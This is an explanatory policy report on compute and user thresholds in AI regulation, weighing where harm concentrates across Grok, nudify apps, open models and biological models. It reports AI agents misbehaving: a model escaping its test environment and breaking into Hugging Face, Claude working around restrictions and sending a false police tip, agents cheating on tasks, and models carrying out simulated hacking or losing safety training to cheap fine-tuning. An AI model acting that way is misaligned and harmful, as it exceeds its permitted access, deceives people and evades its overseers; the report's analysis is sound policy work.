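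Bommasani and colleagues counted Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the world's frontier models in March 2025, but its training compute may have been well below the 10^25 threshold. If its name gives its size, 32 billion parameters, it would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold by the formula. With 15 trillion tokens, it would have used less than a third of the threshold. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, would add an amount that outsiders don't know.

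Unreleased models are another gap. The AI Act's definition excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. Zhang argues that this leaves it unclear whether the duties covered an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Commission's guidelines take a broader view, in which a model's life begins with its first large training run, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. SB 53, by contrast, covers a developer once it starts training a frontier model.

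### A growing number of models over the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as developers spend more on training. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the world's total AI compute, assigned 30% to 40% of it to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. After 1,000 simulations, they forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the range was 45 to 148.

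| End of year | Models above 10^25 (median) | 90% range | Models above 10^26 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 32–64 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 51–119 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 76–201 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 103–306 | 81 |

These figures include some models that will never be available in the EU, and image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose, so they are not a forecast of the AI Office's workload. But Kumar and Manning used a database of only notable models, so their medians are probably somewhat low. When they ran the method on 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within the predicted ranges, though some were close to the edge.

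Their alternative is a line set relative to the largest model so far. A line covering every new model within a factor of ten of the largest would capture a median of 14 to 16 a year through 2028, while the fixed line would cover 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028. In 2023, developers used about 90% of all training compute on models within a factor of ten of the largest, and about 9% on the next tenfold band. As the largest runs grow, this pattern moves up past a fixed line, but a relative line moves with it, so the relative count stays level. However, a model could leave the strict tier without becoming any safer, just because someone else had trained a bigger one. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its distance to the frontier.

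The EU AI Act sets a fixed threshold of 10^25 but defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission says that this level will rise. By 2028, a developer slightly over the threshold may be able to argue convincingly that its model is no longer near the frontier. The Commission would then have to judge each case individually, which a numerical threshold is meant to avoid.

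Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and about 30 by mid-April 2025. At that pace, roughly 20 a year, the total would have reached about 45 by the end of 2025, matching the median forecast. This is a weak test, however, because it relies on a few months' growth, and the forecast range for the end of 2026 is wide enough to include the actual count even if the median is well off. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it may withhold confidential information, so the list may not give a full count.

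The EU's lower threshold covers far more models. The Stack reported that by July 2025, Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above it. Around one in ten of these was above 10^25.

### Is compute a good sign of danger?

In 2024 two researchers gave opposing answers. Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published his case in April and later developed it into a paper with Leonie Koessler. He claims only that compute should trigger closer scrutiny of a model, without settling which rules apply to it. Compute suits this purpose because more of it generally produces a more capable model, developers know the figure in advance, and cloud companies can check it without seeing trade secrets. Heim also argues that a developer trying to evade regulation can lower a test score without making its model weaker, but cutting compute to stay under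 a threshold normally produces a less capable model, which is what the regulator wanted.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She also notes that no model then in use met the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which she sees as a sign that governments were preparing for imagined future models instead of auditing the ones people already used.

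Heim and Hooker disagree more about how serious it is for a threshold to miss a dangerous model than about the facts. Heim accepts that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance. He never expected thresholds to deal with every harm from AI, and he leaves most of those harms to laws on particular uses. Thresholds are only a first filter in this approach, so missing a dangerous model is tolerable if those laws are strong. Hooker's objection is much more serious if they are weak, because regulation then depends almost entirely on the threshold.

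*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that Heim co-wrote, gives evidence both for and against using compute thresholds. A model's average error on new text falls quite smoothly as training compute grows, but compute predicts practical abilities less well. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1/500 of the EU's current threshold of 10^25. Some researchers think such jumps result from how tests are scored. The article also cites an estimate that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a result that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 three years later.

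Hooker's point that no model had reached the 10^26 threshold is now out of date. Two public models had passed it by April 2025, and Epoch AI projects more than 200 by 2030, so many that the group doubts the threshold will remain practical. Her point that the relationship between compute and risk is changing has held up better. Distillation weakens Heim's argument about evasion, since a developer can now cut the compute that counts toward the threshold and keep much of the model's ability. A developer can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total.

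Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, make a different criticism, which would hold even if compute measured ability perfectly. They argue that a modest system built into critical infrastructure can do more widespread damage than a huge model that few institutions rely on, and that large-scale discrimination doesn't require a frontier model. In their view, the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act.

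The only threshold aimed at a particular danger is also gone. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and in April 2024 one model appeared to exceed it, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU and California laws cover only general-purpose models, so a specialised biological model falls outside their thresholds however much compute it uses.

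## How much of the harm comes from the most prominent systems?

Thresholds based on users, compute or revenue make most sense if the bulk of the harm occurs on the systems above them. Ofcom has measured this fairly well for one kind of harm, British teenagers seeing harmful content online, and its results favour governing by prominence.

Ofcom's *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) surveyed children aged 11 to 17 on which of up to 20 kinds of harmful content, including bullying, hate and encouragement of eating disorders, they had come across in the previous four weeks. In March and April 2025, 70% of 1,396 children had seen at least one kind. In November and December, after services' duties to protect children took effect, 73% of 1,625 had. The three-point difference could easily be chance. Ofcom later reviewed the first nine months of the duties in its *Report on content harmful to children*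 (2026) and again found no significant change, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

Among the children who had seen harmful content by the end of 2025, 53% had seen some on TikTok, 36% on YouTube, 34% on Instagram, and 31% each on Snapchat and Facebook. Ofcom notes that this order reflects how popular the services are with children. Many children named several services, so the percentages overlap.

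Ofcom also worked out how many of each service's own young users had seen harmful content there. Multiplying that figure by the share of children who use the service gives the proportion of all the children surveyed who met harmful content on it:

| Service | Children using it | Users who saw harmful content there | All children exposed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 65% | 60% | 39% |
| X | 14% | 61% | 9% |
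| Telegram | 8% | About half | About 4% |

A teenager on X is as likely to see harmful content as one on TikTok, but TikTok exposes more than four times as many teenagers to it. A regulator who could fix only one service should therefore choose TikTok over both X and Telegram. Telegram is nearly as risky for each user, but it is the only one of the three below the EU's threshold of 45 million users.

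The way children come across the material also points to the large services. Just over a third of the exposed children said they had been scrolling their feed at the time, and only 1% had searched for the material.

The survey can't show how much harm lies outside the services it asks about. Ofcom gave children a set list of services and surveyed only those who had used at least one of them. In a pilot with 190 primary school children, a quarter of those who had seen harmful content said they had seen it "somewhere else". The pilot was small and unrepresentative, but a quarter is a large share. The survey also doesn't separate a single glimpse from daily exposure. Some small sites exist mainly to host dangerous material, and the survey counts a child who spends an evening on one the same as a child who scrolls past a cruel comment. Ofcom reported in *UK children protected from more high-risk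 sites* (2026) that several of these sites had blocked British visitors or added age checks after its staff contacted them.

### Grok and the nudify apps

Sexualised deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people, allow a better comparison of the two ends of the market because researchers have studied both. The prominent end is X's chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The long tail is dozens of "nudify" sites and apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

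On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok's public account with requests to undress women and children in photographs. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 4.4 million images from the account in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women.

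Other estimates are higher, mostly because they use wider definitions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million over 11 days. Its definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear. TechSpot reported a figure of 85% from Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's study for the non-profit AI Forensics, found that 53% of 20,000 images from the last week of December and New Year's Day showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. By that count, about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found with different methods.

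The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of 23,338, the figure reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The Center did not look at users' requests, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so it could not distinguish altered photographs of real people from images of invented people.

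Oh made the most direct comparison with the long tail. Bloomberg reported that over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, she counted about 6,700 sexualised or undressing images an hour from Grok, while the five leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour. Even if 79 was the average for each site, Grok produced 17 times as many images as all five together, or 94% of the images in the comparison.

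Oh's count covers public images, but a nudify app normally delivers its images privately to the customer, so traffic is the usual substitute. San Francisco's city attorney, who sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, put their traffic at 200 million visits in six months. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, estimated in July 2025 that 85 sites drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month.

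At Indicator's rate, about 5.5 million people would have visited the sites in nine days. If one in three had made an image, the sites would have matched Grok's 1.8 million. Over a year, the sites would match even the Center's 3 million if one monthly visitor in 74 made an image. People go to these sites to make such images, so the small apps probably produce more in a year than Grok's public account did in its surge. Grok may well have been ahead during the surge, but nobody has published the apps' output, and the traffic figures are older than the Grok ones.

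A count of images also doesn't measure how harmful each one is. Grok posted its images in public, often where the woman in the photograph would see them, and experts told Conger and colleagues that the publicity and scale were unique. But most of the images on X showed people in revealing clothes, whereas nudify apps are designed to produce nudity. A private fake can also reach a victim's classmates or employer. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok made about 40 times that many images in nine days, but an explicit video that stays online for years can do more damage than a bikini picture. The average Grok image could therefore be more or less harmful than the average fake from the long tail.

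The strongest argument for governing by prominence here is that a single company could act quickly. On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. No regulator could get the same result from 85 separate operators with one demand. But X had been in the EU's strictest tier since 2023, and its duty to assess such risks had not prevented the surge.

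The restrictions also did not stop Grok's separate app and website from producing sexual images in private. Futurism (2026) relayed a report by *Wired* that the web version was doing so for free, including images of apparent children. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cited a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Nobody has counted this private output either, so part of what a prominent company's system produces can be as hard to measure as the long tail.

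### Bad behaviour inside large AI companies

Two more cases from prominent firms involve AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In October 2026 Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

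In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and *The Business Times*' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026) report that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku is the small, cheap model in Anthropic's range, so the incident did not involve the company's most powerful system.

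The other case comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. It includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The Chinese financial site East Money reported the cheating rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Google's flagship in the test, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, but the company's cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, the worst rate on the list. Grok 4.7 was next worst, at 50.9%.

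If customers gave Google's two models the same number of similar tasks, Flash would account for 89% of the cheating. Its real share could be higher, since a cheaper model is attractive for bulk work. A threshold based on the company's revenue would cover both models, but one based on each model's training compute could miss Flash, particularly if Google had distilled it from a larger model.

The best and worst scorers all come from very large companies, so Gray Swan's figures cannot show whether small developers' agents cheat more. The figures also measure how often agents cheat in a test, not how much harm they cause. They do show that a company's size is a poor predictor of how well its models behave, and that its best-known model may behave quite differently from the others it sells.

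### Famous systems get caught more often

All these cases came to light partly because the systems are famous. Grok posted its images on a public account, and analysts could buy the data from a company that collects posts on X. Anthropic searched its own records and published the results. A developer with ten employees may not keep such records, and a nudify app's operator has an incentive not to.

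A system's fame can also distort the record of a case. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor with a summary written by an AI system, lists all 3 million images as non-consensual, although the Center had no way of knowing that. On 31 December, near the start of the surge, the detection company Copyleaks estimated one non-consensual image a minute in the stream it watched. It called this estimate conservative, but it is far below the rate implied by the totals above.

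Reporting bias could make famous systems' share of incidents look much larger than it is. Suppose a register lists 100 incidents, 90 of them on famous systems. If an incident on a famous system is ten times as likely to reach the register, the ten incidents on obscure systems represent 100 on the same scale, and the famous systems' share falls from 90% to 47% (90 of 190). Nobody knows the real ratio for deepfakes or AI agents, because no register counts the incidents in the tail. Recruitment on small extremist forums is even less likely to appear in such a register.

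Even large platforms can resist attempts to measure harm on them. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes for the research group AlgorithmWatch that AI-made sexual images on X extend well beyond those made with Grok, and that X blocked the group's attempt to study them. X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over a study of hate speech on the platform. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

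### What share belongs to each end

Researchers can estimate the most prominent systems' share of harm with any confidence only in narrow categories. Large services account for most of the exposure that surveys can detect among British teenagers, and TikTok alone reached 39% of those surveyed. Grok made the great majority of the sexualised images that researchers could see in early January 2026. For child abuse material, the hotline reports described earlier point instead to small hosting sites. No one can yet quantify private deepfakes over a full year, or harm by AI agents, for either prominent systems or the long tail.

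Some harm also involves both prominent and obscure services. Marsh quotes a post on X, which reads like an advertisement for a nudify tool, asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. If a customer finds such a tool on X, makes the image on an obscure site and shares it in a Telegram group, all three services have contributed to the harm. A count based on where people make images would assign that harm to the long tail, while one based on where they find the tools would assign it to X.

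Broughton Micova foresaw part of this difficulty in 2021, when she proposed that the EU consider how interconnected a platform is as well as how many users it has. A ban on nudify tools of any size would make the exact split less important, because it would apply wherever the image was made.

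## How much dangerous ability is found in AI models below the thresholds?

Nudify software has never needed a large AI model. Puri (2026) points out in *Small models, big threats* that DeepNude, the program that made it easy to fake nude photographs in 2019, was a variant of pix2pix, an image model light enough to run on ordinary hardware. Thresholds based on training compute assume that dangerous abilities appear in models that took an unusual amount of computation to train. This was never true of some abilities, such as faking nude photographs, while for others, such as hacking, it is true at first but becomes less so each year.

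### Why ability reaches smaller models

Better training methods are a large part of the explanation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms multiply the effective computation from the same hardware by 2.8 each year, while cheaper hardware multiplies the computation a fixed budget buys by 1.4. Together, these give the same budget about 3.9 times as much effective computation each year, or 60 times as much after three years. Epoch AI finds a larger effect from better software, with developers needing around one-sixth as much training compute each year to reach the same ability. At that rate, an ability that first took 6 × 10^25 FLOP needs only 10^25, the EU's strict threshold, a year later.

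Extra computation also brings the leading developers less and less. Gundlach and colleagues use a standard formula for a language model's error in predicting text:

**error = 1,070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7**

Here C is the training compute, and 1.7 is the error that no amount of training removes, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Ten times more compute cuts the rest of the error by 30%. Gundlach and colleagues compared a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold each year. By their formula, the gap between their models' errors widens for a little over three years and then narrows. The result assumes that models learn by imitating human text. They are unsure whether it holds for models that practise tasks or create their own training data, as many now do, and their real-world figures for small models were inconclusive.

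Developers can also shrink a finished model by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. A 30-billion-parameter model that fills 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter needs only 15 gigabytes at four bits, which fits on a good gaming card. Another method is to train a small model on far more text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent models have had 20 times more data per parameter than researchers considered optimal in 2022. The extra text increases the compute needed to train the model but not to run it.

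Distillation from a larger model is another route. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If true, this would help explain Moonshot's quick progress. Further training of an existing model can also improve it a lot. The Chinese company Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to such post-training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*.

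Finally, a model can make up for less training by computing for longer on each answer. It can reason at greater length, try a problem many times, or work in a loop with tools and a memory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that makes up the difference while answering. None of the thresholds in Ansari's survey counts the computation used to answer.

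Training a model with less compute shifts the cost to the user. Gundlach and colleagues cite a model in which halving the training compute doubles the compute needed for each answer. If that held across the hundredfold reduction in Ansari's example, each answer would cost 100 times as much. An attacker who needs one working exploit could afford that more easily than a spammer who needs a million messages. The extra cost also shrinks with time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, which would cancel a hundredfold increase in two to three years.

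### Fraud and disinformation on ordinary hardware

Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, used records of more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard to measure how fast language models have shrunk at a given level of performance. The study averages each model's scores on six tests of instruction-following, reasoning, mathematics and specialist knowledge. For each date, it takes the models that average above a given score and finds the size that a quarter of them fall below. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. That was a middling score, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52% when the data ended around May 2025. Sizes also fell at every other level Puri checked, up to 50%.

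Leaderboard scores can overstate the abilities of small models, because developers tune the models to well-known tests. Puri acknowledges this and also cites experiments with people, which are better evidence here because a scam depends on fooling people. Language models with only 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and matched many larger models. People correctly identified faces faked by a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were no better at identifying fake speech from models such as MelGAN, which has under 10 million parameters.

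To find out how much computation a criminal would need, Puri simulated four campaigns based on real cases:

| Campaign | Real case | Simulated work |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Ubiquiti Networks lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500–25,000 messages in 15–30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 bots posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit vote | 50,000–100,000 posts in 15–30 days |
| Sexual deepfakes | DeepNude had over 95,000 downloads in its first week | 75,000–150,000 images in 50–100 days |
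| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams in a relative's or friend's voice | Live conversation, with each reply in 1–2 seconds |

Puri ran small open models on a V100, a data-centre chip Nvidia launched in 2017, and recorded the computation used for each word, image and second of speech. In the simulations, Puri then varied the length of messages, the size of images and the size of the language model, up to 30 billion parameters. Puri widened the resulting ranges tenfold in both directions to allow for extra tasks, such as researching victims, and for more efficient software.

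A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could cover much of the estimated range for every campaign. Ten V100s, which Puri says would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would cover even the highest estimates. The disinformation campaign, for example, needs at most 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. A computer generating 50 tokens a second would finish in 2.3 days.

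The models involved are also far below the legal thresholds. Microsoft's Phi-2, one of the models Puri ran, has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, training it took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a four-hundredth of the EU's strict threshold and also below the lower threshold of 10^23.

However, nobody carried out these campaigns. The email simulation assumes that the attacker already has access to the company accounts needed. The computation covers generating the material, but not opening thousands of social media accounts, getting past spam filters or collecting the money. Puri accepts that nobody has fully proved models under 30 billion parameters good enough for the job. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit bots predate today's language models, so lacking them did not stop such people. The study is good evidence that limits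 on computation would not stop these campaigns, but it does not measure how much more damage AI would let attackers do.

### Why a lower limit would catch mostly legitimate work

A government could respond by controlling smaller amounts of computation, for example in its export rules for chips. Puri argues that this would disrupt legitimate work, because ordinary scientific and business tasks need more computation than the campaigns. The study gives these estimates in TFLOP, or trillions of operations:

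| Ordinary task | Computation (TFLOP) |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls for 8 hours in a 20-seat call centre | 10–100 |
| Screening a day's email for 1,000 staff | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects for 4 hours in a self-driving car | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a recommendation system once | 1–10 million |

Puri's claim that each of these tasks takes more compute than every campaign cannot be right for the call centre or the email filter. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 140,000 TFLOP to write the disinformation campaign's 10 million tokens. That is over a thousand times the highest figure for the call centre. The email estimate also contains an arithmetic error, since a thousand employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each receive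 10 million tokens, not 800,000. Correcting this would raise the estimate about twelvefold, but it would still be far below the campaign's.

Puri's policy conclusion holds in a weaker form. Protein prediction and recommendation training need about as much computation as the disinformation campaign, or more, so any limit low enough to stop the campaign's bots would also stop biology laboratories and online advertisers. Legitimate users presumably far outnumber the bot operators.

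These figures are mostly for running models, whereas the EU and American state thresholds are based on the compute used in training. Lowering a training threshold would have a similar effect, since few of the models above the EU's lower threshold are near the frontier.

### How far open models are behind

Serious hacking demands more ability than writing scam emails, so the question there is how close models below the thresholds come to the best ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates training compute where it can:

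| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score | Downloadable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | Yes |

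The four American models are above the EU's strict threshold, and the two Chinese ones, which anyone can download, are below it. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the compute, and the two scores' margins of error overlap. It also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which used about 86 times as much compute. Epoch AI considers its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but both models would be above the threshold unless the estimates were several times too high.

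In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking directly. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated attack on a company network. The attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the network attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and cost about $46 a run, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5.

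AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind and no staff defending its simulated networks. Safeguards made little difference, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and AISI asked again when it did.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 then reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The leading American models averaged 28.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also ranked K3 above GLM-5.2 on a separate test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

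Other studies have measured the lag between open and closed models in different ways. Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks models can complete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks, separating those with public questions from those with private ones.

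| Source | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, public tests | 4–6 months |
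| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, private tests | 8–10 months |

Open models lag nearly twice as far behind on private tests as on public ones, probably because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. The general figures of three or four months are therefore likely too short, and six months is a reasonable working estimate for hacking. It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's later figure is shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025, but the analysis of 17 benchmarks found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

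### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. The model mainly adds post-training to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Before releasing it, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain between versions.

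One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Z.ai similarly calls GLM-5.3's hacking abilities "emergent". Once the weights are public, users can also retrain the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten harmful examples, costing under $0.20, were enough to undo a model's safety training. Restoring knowledge that a developer has filtered out should take more data than removing refusals, but a model that already scores 81% has little left to relearn.

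K3.1 Pro is so large that it may not belong to the long tail. Whether it crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP depends on how many parameters it uses for each token. With 15 trillion training tokens, K3 would reach the threshold if it used about 111 billion parameters per token, or 4% of its total. DeepSeek's V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters. K3 could therefore be on either side of the threshold, and the additional reinforcement learning in K3.1 Pro makes that model more likely to be above it.

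### Biological models

The EU and state thresholds cover only general-purpose models, so they exclude specialised biological ones. EvolutionaryScale used about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a model of proteins. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, a model of DNA, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the Commission's formula, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Both are well below 10^25 FLOP, though above the revoked American threshold for biological models. Most biological models are far smaller.

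In a survey of more than 350 biological models published in early 2025, Epoch AI found that only about 3% had any safeguards. This overstates the danger, because many of the models have little potential for misuse and need no safeguard. As a precaution, the Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, one of the most capable models. A count of safeguards also doesn't measure whether a model would help anyone make a pathogen. Puri notes that someone with an AI-designed virus would still need a laboratory to produce it.

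### How much time a threshold buys

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that abilities spread, but argue that new abilities appear first in the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 essay, proposes testing every model above a threshold for abilities such as helping with bioweapons or major cyberattacks, and restricting only the models that fail. This would spare small developers the cost of the tests and let governments learn of a danger before it spreads. The essay leaves sexual deepfakes to other rules and concedes that dangerous abilities will probably "trickle down to smaller models".

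The record on hacking supports this argument. Since AISI began tracking closed models in 2023, it has found them to be the most capable, and in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had seen. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced that August, was the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October, but it only matched the closed models of early 2026. Testing the largest models that spring would have given several months' warning before a downloadable model caught up.

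The lag itself doesn't come from the threshold, because open models would trail closed ones without any law. A threshold helps by requiring tests that tell defenders what is coming. The warning can then last for roughly these periods:

- Three to seven months before a comparable model is available to download, or perhaps eight to ten if private tests are the better guide.
- About six months before such a model can fall below the EU's threshold, judging by Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.
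- Six to twelve months before one runs on a gaming card costing under $2,500, according to an Epoch AI estimate from August 2025 that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Epoch AI adds that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to benchmarks.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

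Six months is enough for a company to install overdue updates or use the best closed models to search its own software for flaws, but it is far too short for most regulation. About 15 months passed between WhatsApp reporting its user numbers and facing its full duties under the Digital Services Act. Biological defence may be even harder. Puri argues that designing a weapon with AI could be much easier than producing a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population.

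For individual software flaws, the warning time can be far shorter than the lag between models. Developers of open-source programs often publish a repair in the code before users receive the update, and attackers can use the repair to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, and that the attacks needed only one click from the victim.

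There is also no such warning for abilities that did not first appear in the largest models. Small models could already fake nude images and clone voices, and a specialised biological model could become dangerous without any general-purpose model showing the same ability first. When a warning does come, it comes only once, and AISI points out that after the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use.

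## When rules bind the best-known websites, where do their users go?

Dangerous abilities can spread to small AI models even if no user switches systems. Age-check laws for pornography affect users more directly. In the American states that passed them, some of the best-known sites restricted access while others did not, and researchers recorded what people did next. This is the best-measured case of rules that bind only part of a market.

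### Following 100 hours

Brown and colleagues used browsing records from Comscore, a company that rewards people for installing software that logs the sites they visit. The records cover computers, phones and tablets from January 2022 to December 2024. Comscore determines each device's location from details about its owner, so a Texan who reaches Pornhub through a virtual private network (VPN) server in California still counts as a Texan. Most other traffic data would put that person in California.

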